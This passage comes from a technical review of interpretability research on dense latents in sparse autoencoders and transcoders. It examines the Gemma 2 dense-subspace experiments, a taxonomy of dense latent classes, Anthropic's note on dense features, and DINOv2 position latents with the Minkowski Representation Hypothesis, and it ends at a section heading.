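Ordinary latents vary between seeds too. EleutherAI compared two independently trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Only 53% of the latents had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Other set-ups do better. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise consistent features, reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. An average over a whole dictionary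 is weak evidence about dense latents, though, because they are such a small part of it.

Rare latents can also vary across seeds while the subspace they lie in stays stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders across seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. The latents that failed to reappear were mostly rare ones that respond to surface details of the text. Each had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but together they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. The paper's conference abstract also describes a synthetic model with known features, in which autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features. Stability across seeds is therefore good evidence that the dense subspace belongs to Gemma 2's activations, but it doesn't show that the signals inside it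 are dense.

### Other models and layers

In their June 2025 preprint, Sun and colleagues describe the retraining experiment for one layer of one small model. According to a third-party summary of the conference version, they replicated it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The summary also reports that opposed pairs disappear when latents can take negative values, as expected if each pair covers one line. But some of its counts for the original experiment don't match the preprint's chart, so its account of the replications is weak evidence.

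Layer 25 is also an unusual layer to test. The fraction of latents that are dense is steady through the middle of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two layers, where the dense subspace also changes direction sharply. Some of the dense latents at layer 25 belong to a type that is dense only at the final layer. Repeating the experiment at a middle layer, such as layer 12, would show whether the dense latents there also depend on a removable subspace.

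### One dense signal or many sparse features

Even a perfect replication would leave open what the removed subspace contains. Suppose a network has 200 sparse features, each present independently on 0.5% of tokens, and all of them point slightly towards a common direction $u$:

$$d_i = 0.3\,u + 0.954\,v_i ,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other. At least one of these features is present on 63% of tokens. An autoencoder with too few latents to give each feature its own might learn a single latent along $u$, which could fire on up to 63% of tokens. It would look like a dense feature, although the network has only sparse ones.

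Removing $u$ turns each $d_i$ into $0.954\,v_i$, which keeps 91% of its squared length. The 200 features are still present and just as sparse, but they no longer share a direction. A retrained autoencoder should therefore not learn a dense latent, and the same would be true if $u$ had carried a single dense signal.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, hypothesising that some dense latents are "a noisy aggregation of sparse features". They say that distinguishing these from latents that capture dense features is an open challenge. Elsewhere they write that dense latents capture "intrinsically dense features", a stronger claim than the retraining experiment can support.

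The letter latents in layer 25 may be a real example. Some dense latents promote or suppress next words that begin with a particular letter, while latents that activate much less often do the same for longer beginnings such as "br" or "cu". A dense latent for "b" could represent one property of the next word, or it could be what the sparse features for "br", "bl" and "ba" have in common.

One way to separate the two explanations is to train larger dictionaries. A dense latent that exists only because the autoencoder has too few latents should break up into sparse latents as the dictionary grows. The retraining result held when Sun and colleagues doubled the dictionary to 32,768 latents. At layer 12, the latents along the first principal component persisted in a dictionary of a million latents. This is fairly strong evidence against a shortage of latents as the explanation, but only for that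 one direction.

Another test would be to predict the removed component from the sparse latents of the retrained autoencoder. In the example with 200 features, the lost coefficient along $u$ is 0.3 times the number of features present, so the latents would predict it perfectly. They could not predict a dense signal that varies independently of them. Partial success would be harder to interpret. A real dense signal such as position in the sentence correlates with sparse features such as a capitalised first word, so the latents could partly predict it. The prediction could also be poor because the retrained autoencoder had missed some sparse features.

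Sun and colleagues argue that their results challenge the use of a frequency penalty to suppress dense latents. One of them, Rajamanoharan, helped to develop that penalty. Their argument is sound when a latent follows a single dense signal. But if a latent merges 200 sparse features, breaking it up could bring the dictionary closer to the network's own features.

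## What the dense latents of Gemma 2 encode

The retraining experiment links the dense latents to a particular subspace of Gemma 2 2B's activations but doesn't show what they encode. To find out, Sun and colleagues ran automated tests on the dense latents at every layer, using the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents. They grouped the passing latents into six classes.

| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off | Where the class is common |
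|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | above 0.4, either sign | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text at all layers |
| Meaningful word | How well the token's word class predicts whether the latent fires | AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Share of steering effects that go the intended way | above 0.75 | Middle layers |
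| First principal component | Cosine similarity with that component | above 0.75 | Many layers |
| First letter | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that begin with the same character | at least 0.9 | Final layer |
| Output null space | Share of the encoder vector's length in directions the output layer almost ignores | above 0.2 | Last layers |

Sun and colleagues intervened on the model only for the context-binding and null-space latents. Their evidence for the other four classes comes from correlations or from the weights alone, which is weaker evidence that the model uses those directions.

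### Position and word class in the early layers

To test whether dense latents track position, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each latent's direction for 5,000 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long. They computed the rank correlation between this projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. A few latents had clearly stronger correlations than the rest, and a cut-off of 0.4 separates them.

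In layer 5, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences, and latent 8680 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Line breaks added only for formatting did not affect latent 8680, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than the line-break token. Latent 697 tracks position in the whole text.

Some latents track position in the whole text, and they appear throughout the network. They are more surprising than the latents that track position within sentences and paragraphs, because Gemma 2 uses rotary embeddings and earlier evidence for an absolute-position signal was weak in models that use them.

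The dense term of the mixed model requires a graded signal, but the correlations do not show that the signal is graded. A direction that is on for the first 6% of each text and off afterwards would have a rank correlation of about 0.41 with position, which is enough to pass. Latent 4341 could well mark the start of a sentence rather than measure how far the sentence has got. A plot of the average projection against distance from the start of the sentence would show which it does.

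The word-class test used 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a part-of-speech tag on every word. Single classes such as verbs predicted the latents' firing poorly. Sun and colleagues got better results by grouping nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words", which gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At layer 2, for example, latent 15089 fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while its partner, latent 13092, fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in".

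A latent that exactly tracked a property of about half of all words would be easy to accept as a dense feature, but the test also admits latents that fire on only a small part of the words with that property. Because both variables are yes-or-no, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of the latent's active tokens that are meaningful words, and the share of its inactive tokens that are not. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words, and a latent fires on only a fifth of those and on nothing else. Its density is 0.1. All of its active tokens are meaningful words, and 56% of its inactive tokens are not, so the AUC is 0.78 and the latent passes. Many of the word-class latents in layers 0 to 4 have densities only just above 0.05 or 0.1, so some of them may also follow a narrower property, as latent 7507 at layer 3 does by firing selectively on proper nouns.

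### Context-binding latents

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long runs of tokens, and the tokens' positions cannot explain these runs. Sun and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, five passages at a time and asked it to describe what latent 7541 at layer 12 responds to. When all five came from the same text, the descriptions were often specific, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or of the *Beautiful Creatures* books. When the passages came from different texts, the descriptions became vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

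These latents also come in antipodal pairs, and the active member of a pair often switches when the topic changes. Sun and colleagues therefore hypothesised that the pair's line works like a register. Its sign would mark which of the text's current topics a passage belongs to, and the topics themselves would differ from one text to the next. They call these latents context-binding, and tested the hypothesis by steering the model:

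1. They took a text of at least 400 tokens that ended after a line break, and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent in the pair was active.
2. They let Gemma 2 2B continue the text without any intervention.
3. They generated two more continuations, one steered towards each latent. At the last token, they removed the subspace spanned by the pair from the activations and added the chosen latent's direction, at twice the strength the latent had reached earlier in that text.
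4. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each continuation was closer to one latent's phrases or the other's, or whether it was unclear.

Latents 7541 and 2009 illustrate the result. Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text about a casino in Atlantic City. When they steered it towards latent 7541, the continuation was about who owned the casino, and when they steered it towards latent 2009, it was about the company's search for a buyer. In a text about US aid, latent 7541 led to sums of money for Syrian refugees and latent 2009 to remarks by the US ambassador. The judge's verdict matched the direction of steering in all four cases.

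Sun and colleagues counted flips because an unsteered continuation may already favour one latent. A flip is a steered continuation whose verdict differs from the unsteered one, and their score is the share of flips in the intended direction. A pair of latents at layer 13 scored 81.5%, and another at layer 12 scored 76.5%.

If steering only made the model write something different, about half the flips would go the right way, so the baseline is 50%. Sun and colleagues plotted only pairs with at least 40 flips. A pair with exactly 40 needs 31 correct flips to exceed the 75% cut-off, and if the flips were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries. Picking the best pairs out of a few hundred is therefore unlikely to produce several scores this high. General damage to the model also explains them poorly, because the two steered continuations come from pushing the model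 in opposite directions along the same line. The model therefore seems to use the sign of this direction.

Sun and colleagues repeated the judging with phrases from other texts to find out whether the meaning of that sign changes between texts. Across the 11 high-scoring pairs they list, which come from layers 12 to 17, 2.4% to 5.1% of verdicts were "unclear" when the phrases came from the same text, and 53.1% to 79.8% were when the phrases came from other texts. For the pair in the casino example, the share rose from 4.3% to 71.1%.

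This rise rules out a concrete meaning that stays the same across texts. If a latent stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, the phrases that activated it would mention the bridge whichever text they came from, and the judge would match them easily. It does not rule out a single abstract meaning that nobody has named. Suppose one sign of the line meant "background facts" and the other "current developments", which fits both examples above. The judge could easily match phrases from the same text, because they would share names and subject matter with the continuation, but phrases from other texts would share only the abstraction, which the judge could easily miss.

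The vague descriptions of latent 7541 offer a little support for this rival reading, since four of the ten that Sun and colleagues print refer to specific named or identifiable concepts or entities. That could be a real common thread, or just what a language model writes when given five unrelated passages. Sun and colleagues say that a general but uninterpretable feature is difficult to rule out, and that they would expect some loss of detail across texts for any latent. It would help to run the same comparison on latents whose abstract meaning is already known. If the share of "unclear" verdicts also rose to 70% for those latents, such a rise would be little evidence about binding.

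A direct test of binding would have to examine how the model uses the sign. Later attention heads may use it as a label. Tokens about casino ownership would have a positive value and tokens about the buyer a negative one, and a head at the last token would attend to earlier tokens with the same sign and copy their content. To test this, researchers could reverse the sign on all the earlier tokens and steer the last token as before. If the sign is only a label, the continuation should switch to the other topic, but if it has a fixed abstract meaning, steering should have roughly the same effect as before.

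The direction is dense under both interpretations, but they differ on whether it fits the usual definition of a feature, in which a direction represents the same property wherever it appears. A register would be in use on most tokens but would not represent a fixed property, so reading its strongest examples from many texts would never reveal what it does.

### First letters at the last layer

The first-letter test needs no text, because it uses only the decoder and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, whose product gives each latent's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 25, 114 latents passed, of which 21 were dense. Latent 15287, a typical dense example, fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "r".

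The latents for initial letters fire far more often than words beginning with those letters occur. A latent for "u" has a density of 11%, yet words beginning with "u" make up only one or two per cent of ordinary English text. The latent therefore cannot simply signal that a "u" comes next. It might make a small adjustment whenever such a word is possible, or it might suppress these words where they don't fit. The test measures only how the latent affects the output when it fires, and explaining why it fires so often would require studying the contexts in which it does.

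The letter latents are also the class whose status as dense depends most on the cut-off. The seven dense examples that Sun and colleagues list fire on 11% to 16% of tokens, so none would count as dense with a cut-off of 20%. The latents for longer beginnings such as "br" fire on about 0.6% of tokens. A continuum from sparse to moderately frequent latents would fit these numbers better than a separate dense signal, but there are too few examples to be sure.

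### Null-space latents and confidence

The other large class at the last layer concerns directions that $W_U$ almost ignores. In their workshop paper, Stolfo and colleagues had reported that dense latents reconstruct a subspace of the unembedding matrix that earlier work linked to the model's internal computations. To find such latents, Sun and colleagues took the ten directions $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ with the smallest singular values and measured the share of each latent's encoder vector $w$ that lies in the space they span. In terms of length, this share is

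$$\alpha_{10} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10} (u_j \cdot w)^2}}{\|w\|} .$$

The paper's printed formula adds the dot products without squaring them, so positive and negative terms could cancel, but the text describes the quantity as a fraction of the vector's norm.

At layer 25, 99.6% of latents have an $\alpha_{10}$ below 0.2. Of the remaining 65 or so, three quarters are dense, compared with well under 1% of the whole dictionary. These 65 include 40% of the layer's dense latents.

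The cut-off of 0.2 is loose. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.07, so 0.2 is clearly above chance, but a latent with that score has only 4% of its squared length in the null space. The label "null-space latent" can therefore apply to a latent that reads mostly from outside the null space. These latents are also hard to interpret from examples. They typically promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training, which may just reflect how little of each latent's direction reaches the output.

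To test whether the latents affect the model's confidence, Sun and colleagues replaced the component of the residual stream along a latent's decoder direction with the corresponding component of the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is the same for every token. They measured how this changed the entropy of the output on 10,000 tokens of web text. They tested the latents with $\alpha_{10}$ above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair, and 50 random latents as a control. Some null-space latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing its variation lowered the entropy, which means the model became more confident.

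The mechanism behind the confidence neurons in other models would explain this. For example, if replacing the coefficient shortens the activation vector from 14.1 to 10.8, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every logit grows by 31%.

Freezing the normalisation means keeping the old divisor, here the one for a length of 14.1, while still replacing the coefficient. The other components then keep their size, and the logits can change only through the part of the latent's direction that $W_U$ maps directly to them. When Sun and colleagues froze the divisor, the effect on entropy became much smaller. Layer 25 is the last layer, so only the final normalisation and $W_U$ lie between the intervention and the logits. Most of the effect must therefore have gone through the normalisation. The small remaining effect is unsurprising, since a null-space latent can have much of its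 direction outside the null space.

One weakness of the experiment is that the decoder bias need not equal the average coefficient. If the bias has a smaller component along the direction than the average token does, replacing the token's component with the bias's shortens the vector on most tokens and lowers the entropy, even if the original coefficient never varied. In that case, the experiment would have removed a constant. However, latent 14325 and its partner, latent 13748, cover a single line. Sun and colleagues found that the pair's combined activation correlates strongly with output entropy from token to token, which would be impossible if that activation were constant.

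The ablation and the correlation together make this pair the best-supported dense signal in the taxonomy. They also give evidence about how often a model uses a confidence signal, which the work on confidence neurons left open.

Some null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so the result does not extend to the whole class. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents may track the attention sink, which Cancedda had traced to the same part of the space. That would be surprising for a dense latent, because the sink's own signal appears on only one or two tokens of a text. The latents would have to reflect what attention heads copy from the sink to all the other tokens, and at the last layer no attention head remains to use it.

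### How the dense subspace changes with depth

The classes appear in a rough order across the layers. In the early layers, dense latents mostly depend on the current token or its position. In the middle layers they follow the topic of a passage, and in the last layers most of them adjust the output. One class doesn't follow this order because it appears in many layers. It consists of antipodal pairs along the first principal component, such as the pair at layer 12 that persisted across dictionary sizes. These latents generally can't be interpreted from examples, and they don't fit any of the other classes.

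Sun and colleagues also compared the dense subspaces of different layers by measuring the angles between them. They included only latents with a density above 0.2, because the pattern was clearer than with a threshold of 0.1. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ strongly from all earlier ones. The number of dense latents barely changes between layers 5 and 23, so the network seems to replace one set of dense directions with another of similar size.

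The stability over layers 10 to 22 is expected, because a signal stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it. The changes before layer 10 and after layer 22 are harder to explain. Later layers might erase the early position signals or move them to new directions. The early signals might also persist unchanged but become so small relative to what later layers add that the autoencoder no longer uses latents for them. Projecting the activations of layer 15 onto the dense directions of layer 3 would show whether any of the early signal remains.

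### Ten dense latents at Anthropic

"Interpretable dense features", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. It examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, trained on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, those of a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer, but they are used to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks in that layer and later ones. Each latent therefore describes a step in the computation rather than part of the current state.

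The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Many of the interpretable ones concern tokens, syntax or grammar:

- the densest latent fires on content words;
- the second densest fires where a sentence is unlikely to end;
- the fifth and eighth respond to line breaks and commas;
- the ninth fires where a sentence or clause could end.

The content-word latent closely resembles the meaningular-word class in Gemma 2, and the sentence-ending latents deal with similar structure to the sentence-tracking ones. However, when Anthropic compared its latents with those in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the workshop version of the Gemma 2 study, it found a clear counterpart only for the densest.

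A shortage of latents is unlikely to explain the dense ones here. The transcoder had 30 million latents, easily enough to split a broad latent for content words into thousands of narrow ones, and the researchers were surprised that it had not done so.

Unlike the dense latents in Gemma 2, these transcoder latents do not come in antipodal pairs. Anthropic compared each latent's combined effect on all the MLP outputs. The latents for content words, line breaks and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with each other. The two that seem most like opposites, for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and places where it could, had a similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic sees no conflict with the Gemma 2 results. An autoencoder needs two opposite latents to reconstruct a direction that the network uses with both signs, but a transcoder predicts what the network does next, and opposite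 inputs need not lead to opposite outputs. Antipodal pairing therefore depends on the tool, so it cannot serve as a general test for dense features.

The note is much less rigorous than the Gemma 2 study. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The interpretations come from inspecting examples, without a numerical test or an intervention. The researchers also chose latents by rank rather than by a cut-off. Commas probably make up at most about 5% of tokens, so a latent that fired only on commas would not count as dense by the usual definition.

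### What the taxonomy leaves unexplained

Sun and colleagues say they explained less than half of the dense latents. At layer 25, the letter and null-space classes alone could cover up to 60%, so the explained share must be considerably lower at many other layers. That 60% includes null-space latents with no measurable effect on entropy and no known purpose.

Some latents pass more than one test, most often those for sentence and paragraph position, because line breaks tend to follow full stops. The meaningful-word test also overlaps with several others. When a latent passed two tests, Sun and colleagues assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more. They ranked position in the text highest and put context-binding below the letter and null-space tests. The size of each class therefore depends partly on that ranking and on cut-offs that they chose for illustration.

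More seriously, the latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the network uses. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that individual dense latents change with the random seed, which suggests that this happens. If so, the same tests on another autoencoder for the same layer could put different numbers of latents in each class. Sun and colleagues based nearly all of their taxonomy on one autoencoder per layer, in one model.

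Misalignment could make the tests err in both directions. A latent that mixes five independent Gaussian signals in equal parts would have a rank correlation of about 0.43 with each. If one of them is sentence position, the latent counts as sentence-tracking even though four fifths of its variance comes from the other signals. With ten signals, the correlation with each drops to about 0.3 and the latent counts as unexplained, even if every signal in it is simple. Some of the unexplained latents could be such mixtures, and others could be the noisy sums of sparse features that Sun and colleagues also consider possible.

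Researchers could avoid this problem by testing the subspace as a whole. They could predict sentence position from the projections onto all the dense directions together, rather than correlating it with one latent at a time, and compare the result with a prediction from an equal number of sparse directions. The weights on the dense directions would also give the direction within the subspace that best tracks position, whichever mixture the autoencoder learned.

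## DINOv2: three dense position latents among 32,000

Nearly all the evidence from autoencoders so far comes from language models. Vision transformers share most of their architecture but have different inputs and training goals, so if they have dense latents too, a peculiarity of text cannot be the explanation. In a study posted in October 2025 and revised in May 2026, Fel and colleagues concluded that the representations of the vision model DINOv2 are partly dense. Some of their evidence concerns how often latents fire, and the rest concerns the angles between the latents' directions, but two directions can be far from perpendicular even if both latents rarely fire.

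### The model and its autoencoder

DINOv2 is a vision model from Meta, trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. Researchers use its activation vectors as ready-made descriptions of images, from which a simple linear readout can classify the image, outline objects or estimate depth. The version that Fel and colleagues studied has 768-dimensional activation vectors and uses 261 tokens per image, 256 of which represent patches in a 16 × 16 grid.

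They trained their autoencoder on the 1.4 million photographs of ImageNet. It has 32,000 latents, and its BatchTopK rule keeps eight per token on average, so the average density is only 0.025%. To get a dictionary that varies less between training runs, Fel and colleagues required every latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$d_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad s_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j s_{ij} = 1 .$$

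The vectors $c_j$ are 128,000 cluster centres that summarise the activations, and training adjusts the weights $s_{ij}$. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the centres, which in two dimensions would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Even with this restriction, the autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

### Three outliers

Three latents stood out in Fel and colleagues' plot of firing counts against mean activation because they fire weakly across the whole dataset. They mark patches on the left, on the right and at the bottom of the image.

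The paper counts firings by "datapoints", which could mean tokens or images. The plot in the conference version by Fel and colleagues has an axis mark at 100 million firings, far more than the 1.4 million images, so the count must be by token. The images contain about 365 million tokens, so a latent needs about 37 million firings to reach the usual 10% cut-off. An average latent fires about 91,000 times.

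The paper does not give the densities of the three latents, and "across the whole dataset" is consistent with a wide range of densities. A latent that fires only on the leftmost column of every image is active on 100% of images but 6% of tokens, so it would not count as dense by token. One that fires on the left half of every image is active on 49% of tokens. The three latents are probably closer to the half-image case, because they are outliers in the plot for the number of tokens on which they fire.

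The dictionary also contains latents that fire only in a narrow part of the image. Fel and colleagues suggest that these could come from the model's position signal or from biases in the training data. The "bottom" outlier could also come from either, since photographs usually have ground at the bottom and sky at the top. Image content is less likely to explain "left" and "right", because a mirrored photograph looks much like any other. Turning the images upside down would show whether the "bottom" outlier tracks position, in which case it should still fire at the bottom of the frame.

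The Gemma 2 dictionary for layer 25 has roughly 105 dense latents despite being half as large, but that count isn't comparable with DINOv2's three because the DINOv2 autoencoder has room for only eight latents per token. BatchTopK will often drop a direction that varies weakly on every patch in favor of stronger, rarer latents. The count of three therefore applies only to one very sparse dictionary, and DINOv2 could have more dense directions.

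Hundreds of latents fire only on the registers and, like the class-token latent described earlier, look sparse when counted by token. Even a latent that fired on every register of every image would have a density of no more than 1.5%. These latents respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

Some latents are dense within an image and sparse across the dataset. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important latents fires on nearly every patch except those that show the object, but only if the object is somewhere in the picture. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They confirmed the dependence by masking random parts of the image and measuring how the latent's activation changed, with 8,000 model runs per explanation. In a picture of a rabbit, covering the rabbit reduced the activation even though the latent fired on other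 patches. If such a latent fires on 200 of the 261 tokens in a rabbit picture, and one picture in a thousand shows a rabbit, its density is 77% within those pictures and 0.08% overall, which makes it sparse by the usual definition.

### Position, layer by layer

The three outliers would be weak evidence on their own, but Fel and colleagues also looked for position without an autoencoder. They collected activations from a million images at every layer and trained a linear classifier to predict each patch's place in the grid. The classifier learns one weight vector for each of the 256 places. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix $P$ that shows how many dimensions the position signal occupies.

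Up to layer 8, the classifier recovered the exact position with nearly perfect accuracy. Its accuracy then fell sharply, although it could still identify the class token and the registers in the final layer. The dimension of the position signal was high in the early layers and fell steadily with depth to about two at the end. Averaging the activations at each position over all the images gave much the same result, so the finding does not depend on the classifier.

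One of the measures they compared is the stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values of $P$ by the largest of them:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

The stable rank is 2 if the network records the horizontal and vertical coordinates equally strongly and nothing else about position. Squared singular values of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on also give about 2, but they involve many dimensions. Two coordinates are the more likely explanation, because when Fel and colleagues plotted the position vectors along their principal components, the vectors from the last layers formed a smooth, flat sheet.

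They compare the early layers to place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that each respond when the animal is in one spot. The late layers resemble a code with one axis for each coordinate. If every place has its own feature, each feature is present on one patch per image, or 0.4% of tokens, whereas two coordinates would both have a value on every patch. The representation of position could therefore change from sparse to dense between the early and late layers.

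The evidence is better for the dense end of this change than for the sparse end. A high-dimensional position signal could consist of place-like features, but it could also consist of waves across the image, each of which varies on every patch. Telling these apart requires knowing how the activations along each direction are distributed, which the dimension of $P$ does not show.

The drop in accuracy after layer 8 needs a separate explanation, because two dimensions are enough to identify all 256 places. If $p_i$ is the point for place $i$ on the flat sheet and $x$ is a patch's position signal, then

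$$\arg\max_i \left(p_i \cdot x - \tfrac12 \|p_i\|^2\right) = \arg\min_i \|x - p_i\|^2 ,$$

so a linear classifier with a suitable constant for each place simply chooses the nearest point. It would make no mistakes if the position signal were precise. The low accuracy suggests instead that position has become faint compared with everything else that varies between patches. This agrees with the low activations of the three outliers. Within single images, position also lines up best with the third and fifth principal components, which carry less variance than the first two.

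The studies described earlier found a similar decline in small text encoders that add a position vector to each token at the start. DINOv2 also gives each patch a position vector at the start, so a position signal is expected. The result matters for the mixed model because some of that signal remains in the last layers in a form that varies on every patch.

The number of outliers also fits a two-dimensional signal, because latents cannot be negative and so it takes at least three to cover a plane. Left, right and bottom would be enough, without a fourth latent for the top, if the left and right directions both leaned slightly towards the top. Fel and colleagues do not report the angles between the three directions, or how much of each lies in the plane that the classifier found. Either number would show whether the autoencoder and the classifier found the same signal.

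### Smoothness that does not come from position

If we compute the principal components of DINOv2's patch activations for one image and show the first three as red, green and blue, neighbouring patches get similar colours. The colours change at the edges of objects, so the objects stand out clearly.

Position could have caused this smoothness, since neighbouring patches have similar coordinates. Fel and colleagues tested this by removing the position directions from the activations, much as Sun and colleagues removed the dense subspace from Gemma 2, and recomputing the colours. In their example, a photograph of a rabbit, the colours still varied smoothly and followed the animal's outline.

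They take this as a sign of structure beyond linear sparsity, but a purely sparse code would also produce smooth pictures. Two neighbouring patches of fur show nearly the same thing, so they should activate mostly the same latents at similar strengths. A fairer test would compute the colours from the autoencoder's reconstructions, which use about eight latents per token. If these pictures were equally smooth, sparse features alone could explain the smoothness.

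### How far the directions are from perpendicular

Fel and colleagues' version of the linear representation hypothesis requires all directions to be nearly perpendicular, which they measure by the largest overlap between any two:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i \cdot d_j| .$$

A Grassmannian frame is the arrangement that minimizes the largest overlap between any two directions. No formula gives one for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, so the researchers searched for an approximate one, which took six hours on a data-centre GPU. Its largest overlap was 0.066. For random directions, a typical overlap is 0.036, but the largest among the half a billion pairs would be about 0.2.

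The learned directions overlap more than the random ones. Most pairs are close to perpendicular, but some directions form tight clusters, and a few pairs point in nearly opposite directions. The singular values of the dictionary fall off more steeply than those of either comparison set, so the directions are concentrated in some parts of the space and almost absent from others. The clusters partly match the tasks researchers use the model for. For example, the 100 latents that matter most for outlining objects are more similar to each other than 100 random latents are.

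Part of this crowding probably comes from the method. Fel and colleagues point out that activations vary more in some directions than in others, so an autoencoder that minimises squared error will use more latents for those directions. Their restriction on the dictionary should have the same effect, because an average of real activation vectors tends to lie in the same region as the vectors themselves. Random directions and Grassmannian frames lack this restriction. A comparison with 32,000 randomly chosen cluster centres would show how much of the crowding is due to training.

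Examples of opposed pairs in the conference version include vertical and horizontal lines, white and black shirts, and a person on the left and a person on the right. A single such pair raises $\mu(D)$ to nearly 1, its maximum, however well the other directions are arranged. But if the two latents are the two ends of one scale, as Fel and colleagues suggest, they form one signed direction, and the overlap between them causes no confusion. In Gemma 2, the most nearly opposite latents were also among the densest, but that need not be true in DINOv2, since white shirts and black shirts are both rare.

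Fel and colleagues also tested whether latents that fire together point in similar directions. The correlation between joint activity and similarity of direction was 0.28, so each accounts for only 8% of the variance in the other. If the network arranged its features only to avoid interference, we would expect a zero or negative correlation, because two features interfere only when both are present.

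They warn that a positive correlation may be built into any method of this kind. If $Z$ holds the latents' values, with a row for each token, then multiplying each pair's joint activity by its similarity and adding up the products gives

$$\text{tr}\!\left(Z^\top Z\, D D^\top\right) = \|ZD\|^2 ,$$

which is the squared size of the reconstruction and can't be negative. The argument is suggestive but incomplete. The sum includes the product of each latent with itself, which is always positive, so the sum over pairs of different latents could still be negative. Either way, a correlation this weak says little about how the network arranges its features.

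Only some of these findings bear on density:

| Finding | Evidence about density | Evidence about near-perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents fire across the dataset | Direct | None |
| Late layers keep about two dimensions of position | Good, if both coordinates vary on every patch | None |
| Pictures stay smooth without position | Weak | Weak |
| Directions overlap more than random ones | None | Against, but partly due to the method |
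| Singular values fall off steeply | None | Against, but partly due to the method |
| Opposed pairs | None without their densities | Against, unless each pair counts as one line |
| Correlation of 0.28 | None | Weak |

All the results in the lower part of this table could appear in a dictionary of rare latents, and none of them would appear in a network with a few dense directions that are each perpendicular to everything else.

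### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose a different explanation for all of these findings. In it, the basic units are points in activation space, which they call archetypes, and the network represents a patch by mixing a few of them. A patch of a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "left" among the positions and "foreground" among the depths. Its activation vector would be the sum of the three mixtures.

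Formally, the archetypes $a_j$ fall into $m$ separate groups $T_1, \dots, T_m$, called tiles, and each activation vector has the form

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij} = 1, \qquad |S| \ll m .$$

Here $S$ is the set of tiles the token uses. The weights within each of these tiles add up to one, so the tile contributes a point in the convex hull of its archetypes. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which is the set formed by adding every point of one shape to every point of another.

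The proposal allows for both dense and sparse parts. Suppose that a tile has only two archetypes, $a_1$ for the left edge of the image and $a_2$ for the right edge. Its contribution is

$$z\,a_1 + (1 - z)\,a_2 = \tfrac12 (a_1 + a_2) + \left(z - \tfrac12\right)(a_1 - a_2) .$$

This is a constant plus a signed multiple of one fixed direction, like the mean and the dense term in the mixed model. A position tile would be in use on every patch and would supply a dense part, while a tile for animals would be in use only on some patches. The hypothesis also limits the multiple to between −½ and ½, whereas on the linear account a feature can grow indefinitely.

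#### The link to attention

Attention gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. An attention head computes a value vector from each token and outputs a weighted average of these vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the output always lies in the convex hull of the values. The block then multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results, which gives a sum of weighted averages, as in the formula above, with one tile for each head.

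The match is imperfect. The hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes, but a head's values depend on the image, so the corners of its hull move from one image to the next. Every head contributes to every token, which conflicts with the condition that only a few tiles are in use. The residual stream also contains outputs from many attention blocks and from MLP blocks, which do not take averages.

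Fel and colleagues prove the stronger result that the heads can reach every point of the Minkowski sum if they can produce any pattern of attention weights. In a network of this size, each head's query has 64 entries, which is too few to produce every pattern over 261 tokens. The result therefore does not apply to DINOv2 on whole images.

DINOv2's training may be a better reason to expect archetypes. It teaches the model to match each image, and each hidden patch, to a mixture of learned prototypes, with 128,000 prototypes for each of the two tasks. A network trained this way could well arrange its activations around archetypes. But this reason would not apply to models with other training goals, including language models.

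#### The evidence for it

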